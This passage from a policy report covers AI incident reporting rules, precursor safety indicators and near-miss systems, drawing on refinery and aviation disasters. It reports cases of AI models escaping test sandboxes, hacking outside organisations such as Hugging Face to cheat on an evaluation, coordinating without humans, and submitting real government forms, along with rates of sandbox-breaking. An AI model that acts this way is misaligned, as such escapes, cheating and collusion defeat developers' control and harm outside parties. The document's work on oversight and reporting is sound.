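The EU deadlines in the table come from the Code, and SB 53's 24-hour rule can shorten California's deadlines. Most of the EU categories don't require injury, but nearly all require some kind of harm. The clearest exception in the American laws is the deception category, which covers only a narrow kind of behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

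In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI staff later revealed that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement.

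The attack caused no deaths or injuries, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no serious harm to property. But OpenAI said that tightening security for training and evaluation in response had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company published a technical report on the attack and allowed an outside investigation.

After OpenAI lost control of its models, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The loss of control had injured no one, and the damage was far below the catastrophic thresholds.

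The deception category comes closest, because models that cheat on an evaluation are trying to mislead the people running it. But the category also requires the model to use deception against its developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks through a barrier without deceiving anyone does not meet the definition, no matter how dangerous the breakout is.

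OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because none of the listed harms followed. European Commission guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

If only injuries or deaths trigger reporting, too much depends on luck, because whether an escaped agent injures anyone depends partly on which computers it happens to reach. The same containment failure could be reportable if the agent disrupted a hospital and a patient died, but not if it reached a company that hosts software. A regulator trying to learn why developers lose control of their models would want to hear about both cases.

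### Other agents that got out

*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

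Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

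Some cases involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

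Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American reporting threshold. They add that the companies are mostly not responsible under other laws either, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access. Ayres and Balkin identified the same problem in defamation law, but here the AI's action would probably be a crime if a person did it deliberately.

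The cases also show a weakness in the deadlines. In July a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a deadline of 15 days from discovery would have done little to shorten it. Such a deadline also gives companies more time to report if they monitor their agents poorly.

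An official definition would probably cover most of these events. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The guidance uses "control incident" for any significant "uninstructed" behaviour by which an agent breaches the limits its operator set on the task or weakens human oversight. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

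The guidance also defines a control near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Control near-misses occur at an earlier stage than near misses to a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack was a full control incident, but it was at most a near miss against a threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

The word "uninstructed" limits the definition. If a criminal uses a hidden instruction to make an agent attack a hospital, the agent is following instructions, so the guidance does not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. A law that used only this definition would cover escapes but could miss some of the worst misuse.

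### Proposals for earlier triggers

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, a British and American research organisation, makes seven recommendations. The first two are to make near misses reportable and to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these changes would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an evaluation and caused none of the harms on California's list.

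GovAI's next three recommendations concern evidence: independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to tell which agent did what, and rules on what data developers must keep. It also recommends pilot schemes that protect companies that report early and candidly. It wants developers to plan how to fix failures and regulators to check that they have done so, along with a system for sharing the lessons across the industry.

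GovAI starts from incidents that the laws missed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested the design of the rules more systematically in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten incidents, including cyber-espionage, sexual deepfakes and military targeting. Five qualified for full escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither.

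This exercise revealed four designs that cause reporting systems to miss incidents. The most relevant to catastrophes is requiring reports only after confirmed harm, when the danger arises earlier. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but have no way to find out whether the person went on to build it. If the law requires the developer to report only after an injury, the one company that knows about the danger may never learn that it has a duty to report.

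Gomez and colleagues would therefore drop the harm requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The events they would escalate immediately are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control.

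Another weak design is to assess every incident separately. One burst of deepfakes reached about 6,700 images an hour, yet perhaps no single image would seem severe enough to report. European financial regulation deals with this by making firms add up computer failures that have the same cause. A similar rule for AI agents could combine many small escapes caused by one weakness in a testing environment.

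Thresholds can also be hard to apply or leave gaps. Developers cannot easily tell from their data whether a model has infringed a duty that protects fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easier to check, but a serious breach that affects 10,000 people can fall below both. Laws written around separate events also don't fit continuous harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators set a tolerated level and act when the rate rises abnormally above it.

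The test covered only ten cases, and the researchers chose both the cases and the criteria. Worryingly, the framework discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers list as a near miss involving a weapon of mass destruction. Even a framework with a near-miss criterion can therefore exclude the kind of event that a regulator concerned about catastrophes would most want to examine.

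OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has also asked for changes. In August 2026 it said California should require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for signs of serious trouble, such as a model hacking into other systems or reading confidential data. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules at every stage of development. A duty to monitor is a conduct rule, but reporting rules depend on monitoring because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed.

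*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, puts more weight on implementation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how it sorts this information is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

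Accountability also depends on who has to report incidents. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and agents also need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer would be in a position to detect or report such a worm.

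### The case for a narrow trigger

A broad trigger could produce more reports than a regulator can read. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and an agent takes a significant uninstructed action in one of every 100,000. If each such action must be reported, the developer files ten reports a day, or about 3,650 a year. If one report in a thousand reveals a serious weakness, the regulator has to find the three or four important ones each year. With a harm trigger, the regulator might receive no reports in most years, but it would read any it did receive.

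Reviewing incident reports also costs money. SB 53 covers only narrow categories of incidents, but the legislative analysis estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year for its duties under the law, which include reviewing these reports. Companies would have to pay for better monitoring and investigation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a chief executive who doubts that OpenAI's competitors can absorb such costs as easily as OpenAI can. The rules OpenAI asks for may therefore help it stay ahead of competitors as well as protect the public.

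The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made related complaints about SB 53 while it was still a bill. They argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the whistleblower provisions used subjective terms, which people could interpret differently when researchers disagree about what is risky.

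That last objection would apply more strongly to near misses. An injury is usually easy to recognise, but engineers can disagree about whether an event created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident. A cautious company would report everything, while a less cautious one could report very little and defend its judgement later. Their totals would then differ more because of how they interpreted the rule than because of how their models behaved.

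Evaluators deliberately put models in situations where they might misbehave, so a company that tests thoroughly will see more alarming behaviour than one that hardly tests. SB 53 protects this work by making an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. Extending the law to everything in training and evaluation, without a similar exception, could make careful testing look like a bad safety record.

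These objections are strong against making every near miss reportable, and stronger against punishing companies for near misses. They are weaker against requiring reports of a short list of specific events, like the WHO's list of diseases. Companies can usually determine, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, whether an agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. A trigger based on such access would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the Gemini attacks, but not every unexpected action inside a test. It would have missed the visa forms, because the model used a public form, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much reporting of minor cases to require.

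### What governments have done since the incidents

The White House responded quickly after the visa applications came to light. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that disclosing and remedying incidents was a national security obligation for all AI companies. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST published its guidance the following day, but compliance is voluntary.

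In November, the Trump administration's AI task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). These reports would come from victims, who may discover an attack before the developer does. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force also advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

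On 3 December, the task force's chairs and AI company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord the companies had signed in September. The companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

SB 53 is one way federal guidance could gain legal force. California may designate a federal document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that chooses to follow that document then violates state law if it doesn't meet those standards. The NIST definition might not qualify by itself because, although it is broader than California's on escapes, it leaves out catastrophic misuse by people.

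The EU has the stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily after the summer's attacks, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

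A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. News reports have called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. It is preparing formal investigations that could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The outcome may depend on where the attacks began, because the AI Act exempts research activities. Some lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's plans say the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act's duties would not cover the stage of development at which both companies' models escaped.

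## Choosing precursor indicators

Incident rules apply only after an event. Regulators can get earlier warning from precursor indicators, which are measured conditions that probably make a catastrophe more likely, such as a dangerous capability or a broken safeguard. The oil and chemical industries have long used such measures, because major explosions are too rare at any one plant to show how safe the plant is.

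Safety engineers distinguish lagging from leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts past failures, such as injuries, leaks and near misses. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are in working order, for example by the share of equipment inspections a plant completes on time. Precursor indicators describe a state rather than an event, so they are usually leading.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

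The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the refinery's injury rate had been a third of the industry average. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the "best ever".

Other measures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The refinery also kept a list of process safety tasks, which were needed to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases. The share it completed fell from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline began after BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003.

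The only safety measure in the bonus plan for 2003–2004 was the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. BP counted a death the same as any other injury. A BP vice-president said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

Falls, cuts and similar accidents cause most workplace injuries. Harnesses and goggles can prevent many of them, but they don't protect against a faulty gauge. Managers at the Texas City refinery knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter and sight glass and a pressure valve were malfunctioning, but nobody repaired them.

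The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on workplaces where they were high. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA had promised to take catastrophic risk into account. Yet from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspections at oil refineries.

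### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean operated for BP. Company executives had flown to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time injuries, according to the CSB's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012). At Texas City, contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their safety record.

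BP had some leading indicators for the Gulf. The CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces a table of the company's safety figures for 2009, which shows no deaths and very few days lost to injury. The table also has rows for overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risks, and follow-up work on those assessments, but BP reported no numbers for any of the three. The table has no row for well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can lead to a blowout.

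Transocean required everyone on the rig to submit a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. Some of the crew were afraid to report problems because they had seen colleagues punished. Others filled in pointless cards to meet the quota, and people at safety meetings discussed the number of cards rather than their contents. About eight months before the blowout, Transocean's president complained in an email that the company's leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics".

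Transocean later described 2010 as its "best year in safety". Its formula for executives' safety bonuses produced a payout of 115%, which the board's committee cut to 67.4% because of the deaths. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the dead workers' families.

### The four tiers

After Texas City, the CSB recommended that the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, jointly develop a standard for process-safety indicators. The unions withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009. The resulting standard, API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (RP 754, 2010), won final approval a week before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. API wrote it for refineries and petrochemical plants, not offshore drilling.

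| Tier | What it measures | Example | Intended audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A leak above a set quantity for that chemical | The public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak above a lower quantity | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The liquid in a tank rises above its safe limit | The company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Overdue checks on safety-critical equipment | The company |

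The standard excludes slips, trips and falls unless they happen while workers are responding to a release. The first three tiers mostly count events, and Tier 3 includes many near misses. Only Tier 4 consists mainly of precursor indicators.

API defined Tiers 1 and 2 the same way for every company, but companies choose their own measures for Tiers 3 and 4. The public can therefore compare companies best on the indicators that give the least warning. In 2012 the CSB's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, welcomed the standard but wanted API to put more emphasis on leading indicators. Frontier AI has a similar problem, because developers choose most of their own tests.

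### Four tests for an indicator

These failures suggest four tests. A good indicator lies on a causal path to the catastrophe, can be measured repeatedly, changes when safeguards improve, and is hard to improve without reducing the risk.

An analyst can find causal paths by starting from the harm and working backwards. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted one such engineering method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, for AI. They tried it on three systems, including one for predicting sepsis in premature babies.

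In the earlier example of the water treatment plant, the hazard might be that an AI agent can change the chemical dose without an operator noticing in time. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, lists the actions that could turn the hazard into harm, and asks how each could happen. For example, someone might steal a password, or an alarm might fail. Useful indicators would include the number of agents with passwords to the dosing equipment and the share of alarms that work when tested. Rude replies from the water company's chatbot would be easy to count, but the count wouldn't be a useful indicator because those replies aren't a step toward this harm.

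Repeated measurement matters because one reading cannot show a trend. An indicator must also respond to safeguards, or a company that makes its system safer will get no credit for it. Transocean's cards badly failed this requirement because the crew could meet the quota without making the rig any safer.

The table applies all four tests to two refinery indicators and four from frontier AI.

| Indicator | On a causal path? | Repeatable? | Moves with safeguards? | Hard to game? |
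| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal-injury rate | Barely, for explosions | Yes | Not with those against explosions | No |
| Overdue checks on safety-critical equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since workers can tick boxes |
| AI capability threshold | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, since weak testing can hide a capability |
| Share of misuse attempts that get past safeguards | Yes, for misuse | Yes | Yes | Only if outsiders choose the attempts |
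| Unauthorised behaviour in a sandbox | Yes, for loss of control | Yes, if the scenarios stay the same | Yes | Only if the developer cannot train on the scenarios |
| Unauthorised behaviour in monitored use | Yes, for loss of control | Yes, if the monitoring stays the same | Yes | Partly, since weaker monitoring finds less |

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are the best-established precursor indicators for frontier AI. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. Google DeepMind's framework uses similar "critical capability levels". Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to set measurable risk tiers. They must define these tiers by what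 a model can do, and may add its behavioural tendencies or estimates of the risk.

Capabilities of this kind lie on a causal path, because a model can't give a novice that help without the relevant knowledge. They are harder to measure reliably, partly because the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw the capability out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction. It added stricter protections because it could not rule that out.

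Capability thresholds fail the third test, because a model is just as capable after its developer adds a filter. OSHA's process-safety rule has a similar trigger. It covered the unit that exploded at Texas City because the unit held more than 10,000 pounds of flammable substances. That quantity is enough for a serious explosion, so it helps identify which companies need to take precautions, but it would be the same whether or not the valves worked.

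Risk managers deal with this by pairing a key risk indicator, which measures the danger, with a key control indicator, which measures the safeguard. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has proposed this approach for frontier AI. The risk indicator might be a model's score on a test of virology laboratory skills, and the control indicator might be the share of misuse attempts that get past the model's safeguards. If the score rises, the developer has to reduce that share.

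### What a fall from 39% to 3.1% means

Developers also measure how often their models do things nobody authorised. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from an isolated test environment (a sandbox) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

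The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. By the standard-error formula used for hiring tests, a gap that wide reaches two standard errors after about ten scenarios per model. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would need about 62,000 scenarios per model to reach that threshold, so those two results are best treated as a tie.

The fall is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 takes fewer unauthorised actions in situations like these, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. But the risk of catastrophe may not have fallen by the same factor of nearly 13. Most of the actions may have been shortcuts, such as using a password the model had found to finish a task. Suppose that in 1,000 scenarios Mythos 5 took 380 shortcuts and made 10 determined attempts to escape, while Mythos 5.2 took 21 shortcuts and still made 10 attempts to escape. Those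 totals would match the published rates, but the most dangerous behaviour would be as common as before. Texas City's injury rate was similarly misleading because common, minor accidents dominated the total.

The number of unauthorised actions also depends on how many tasks people give the model. If they gave the new model 13 times as many tasks, the expected number of unauthorised actions would be slightly higher than before. The rate also largely leaves out misuse, as does NIST's definition of a control incident.

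Rates from ordinary use avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, took unauthorised actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own. This is reassuring about a typical response, but a rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 10,000 responses with unauthorised actions in every 100 million.

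Counts like these also depend on how well a company searches. Anthropic used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during testing, and in July 2026 it disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, so the count rose even though the models' behavior had not changed.

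### No catastrophes to calibrate against

An indicator that passes all four tests may still predict catastrophes poorly. To judge it, a regulator would want to know its hit rate (the share of catastrophes it flags in advance) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe systems it flags).

Refineries can at least partly test whether their precursor indicators predict accidents. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test each Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicator for its "leading value". A company can check whether plants with more overdue inspections go on to have more leaks. Leaks are common enough to make this practical, since the Texas City refinery alone had 607 losses of containment in one year.

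An indicator's hit rate, the share of catastrophes it flags in advance, is undefined for AI catastrophes because none has occurred. Even if ten occurred and the indicator flagged them all, the method used for clean records would show with 95% confidence only that the hit rate was above 74%.

Many models have caused no catastrophe, but a regulator can't calculate an indicator's false-alarm rate from them without knowing which were actually safe. Suppose an indicator flagged 6 of 20 such models. Some of the six may have been dangerous and avoided catastrophe by luck. Others may have been safe only because the flag led their developers to add safeguards. Even if the regulator knew both the false-alarm rate and the share of dangerous models the indicator flags, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous would still depend on how common dangerous models are.

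Developers could instead calibrate indicators against lesser harms, for example by checking whether models that break out of sandboxes more often also break into more real systems, and there are now a few real cases to start with. This would be worth doing, but it would show only that the indicator predicts break-ins, not that it predicts mass deaths. The refineries have the same gap between leaks and explosions, and they rely on their understanding of how one leads to the other.

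### Can causal knowledge replace calibration?

One reply is that outcome statistics are unnecessary if we understand the causes well enough. Sixteen minutes before the explosion at Texas City, the tower held 158 feet of liquid while the control-room display showed 7.9 feet. We can tell that a gauge error like that is dangerous without data on earlier explosions.

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core by breaking each possible accident into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. Several of the steps towards an AI catastrophe can also be tested separately. A developer can measure how often an agent tries to leave its sandbox and how often the barriers stop it, and a water company can measure how quickly its operators notice a wrong chemical dose.

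But multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If an accident takes four steps and the probability estimate for each step could be wrong by a factor of 3, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, a factor of about 9 is more typical. Uncertainty on that scale makes it hard to say which of two developers is safer.

It is harder to choose indicators for a path to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. BP's hazard analyses at Texas City did not treat an overfilled tower as a credible cause of a release, so the refinery never put the tower's level instruments on its priority list for maintenance. The analysts were specialists working with pumps and pipes, in an industry with a century of experience. AI is much less well understood, and Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can itself discover ways to fail that are missing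 from the analyst's diagram.

Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the path to catastrophe is short and engineers can test each step, as with an agent that has the password to a water plant. It is much weaker for a long chain of events in which a model deceives its developer for months. A worsening indicator on a known path is a good reason to make a developer explain itself or fix the safeguard, even if nobody can estimate the catastrophe's probability. An improving indicator is weaker evidence of safety because it covers only the paths that someone has thought to measure.

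## Collecting and counting near misses

A near miss can reveal a path to disaster that nobody had thought to measure. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

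The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in response, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The system began operating in April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for American aviation and punishes people who break them, so pilots have reason to be careful about what they tell it. The FAA therefore pays NASA to collect their reports. The reporting system's analysts are not allowed to have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

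Anyone can report anything that seemed unsafe. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, private and other general-aviation pilots sent 1,418, and flight attendants sent 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent a few hundred each.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports of the same event into one record and sometimes phone the reporter for details. The reporter's name is on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. The analysts remove anything else that could identify people, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2011), nobody had breached the system's confidentiality in more than 34 years.

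Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
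- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

The FAA cannot use the report in a disciplinary case, but it can act on information from another source, such as a controller's complaint. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert that a painted X was hard to see in bad weather, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge it and move it closer to the runway. NASA has no power to order such changes. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

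### Do near misses predict disasters?

Many safety managers treat small accidents as evidence of how likely large ones are. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. If that ratio were fixed, a factory could estimate its risk of a major injury by counting its near misses, and halving the near misses would halve the major injuries.

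Nobody can check Heinrich's estimate, because the records behind it are lost. He also counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as a "major injury", so the term covers milder injuries than it suggests. In 1969 Frank Bird, another insurance safety specialist, studied about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies. For every serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without injury or damage.

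The ratio also changes over time. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele cites American insurance data showing that the frequency of workers' compensation claims under $2,000 fell by 34% between 1999 and 2003, while the frequency of claims over $50,000 fell by only 7%. If there had been 300 small claims for each large one in 1999, there would have been about 213 in 2003.

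A weaker version of Heinrich's idea has more support. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) used 13 years of data from more than 25,000 American mining sites. They found that a death was more likely at sites with a higher number of less severe injuries. The strength of the relationship depended on which injuries they counted and for how long.

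Results for airlines were less encouraging. In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines' rates of non-fatal incidents in the 1990s with their passengers' risk of death. The correlation was slightly negative, so passengers on airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of death. This doesn't show that incidents make flying safer, because with only about ten major airlines, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. But a passenger could not have used the incident rates to choose the safest airline.

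For catastrophes, a description of a near miss may therefore be more useful than a count. The United crew's escape was a single event, so no one could estimate a rate from it. But it showed how a crew could misread the instruction, and a warning about that could have helped TWA's pilots.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

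Less than two months after the collision, the NTSB published counts of earlier close encounters at the airport, in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport* (2025).

| October 2021 to December 2024 | Number | Share of commercial flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial arrivals and departures | 944,179 | |
| Helicopter and airliner less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1 in 62 |
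| Helicopter and airliner less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 1 in 11,100 |

The wider category averaged about 13 encounters a day. The NTSB also found that airline crews received cockpit collision-avoidance alerts to take evasive action because of a helicopter at least once a month from 2011 to 2024.

These data existed before the collision. The NTSB concluded that the collision probably happened in part because the FAA had put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision. Another cause was that air traffic control relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

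The counts would have justified moving the route, but they could not have predicted when a collision would happen. One collision and 85 very close encounters are compatible with anything from a 1 in 3,400 to a 1 in 16 chance of collision per encounter. The NTSB counted these encounters because of the collision, so learning how well such counts predict disaster would require the same figures for airports that had no collision.

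### When people take a near miss as proof of safety

The FAA's inaction fits a common mistake, which is to treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had avoided failure only by luck. All three managers had made the same decisions, but participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

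In another of their experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover with a severe storm on the way. They all learned that driving through the storm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Half also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups accepted the 40% figure, although surviving earlier storms might have been a good reason to think the danger was lower. Those who had read about the earlier storms were more comfortable with the same risk.

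Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. A report on an escaped AI agent should therefore explain what stopped the agent and what it could have reached otherwise, because reporting only that nobody was harmed could make readers more complacent.

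### What the AI records contain

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. There are several catalogues of AI incidents, but they rely heavily on news stories. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a mostly automated monitor that was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

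Automation produces some odd entries. OECD software labelled one news story about AI-assisted cybercrime a "hazard", although the story described no specific attack that had caused harm. An entry from 2 December 2026 covers interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to human extinction.

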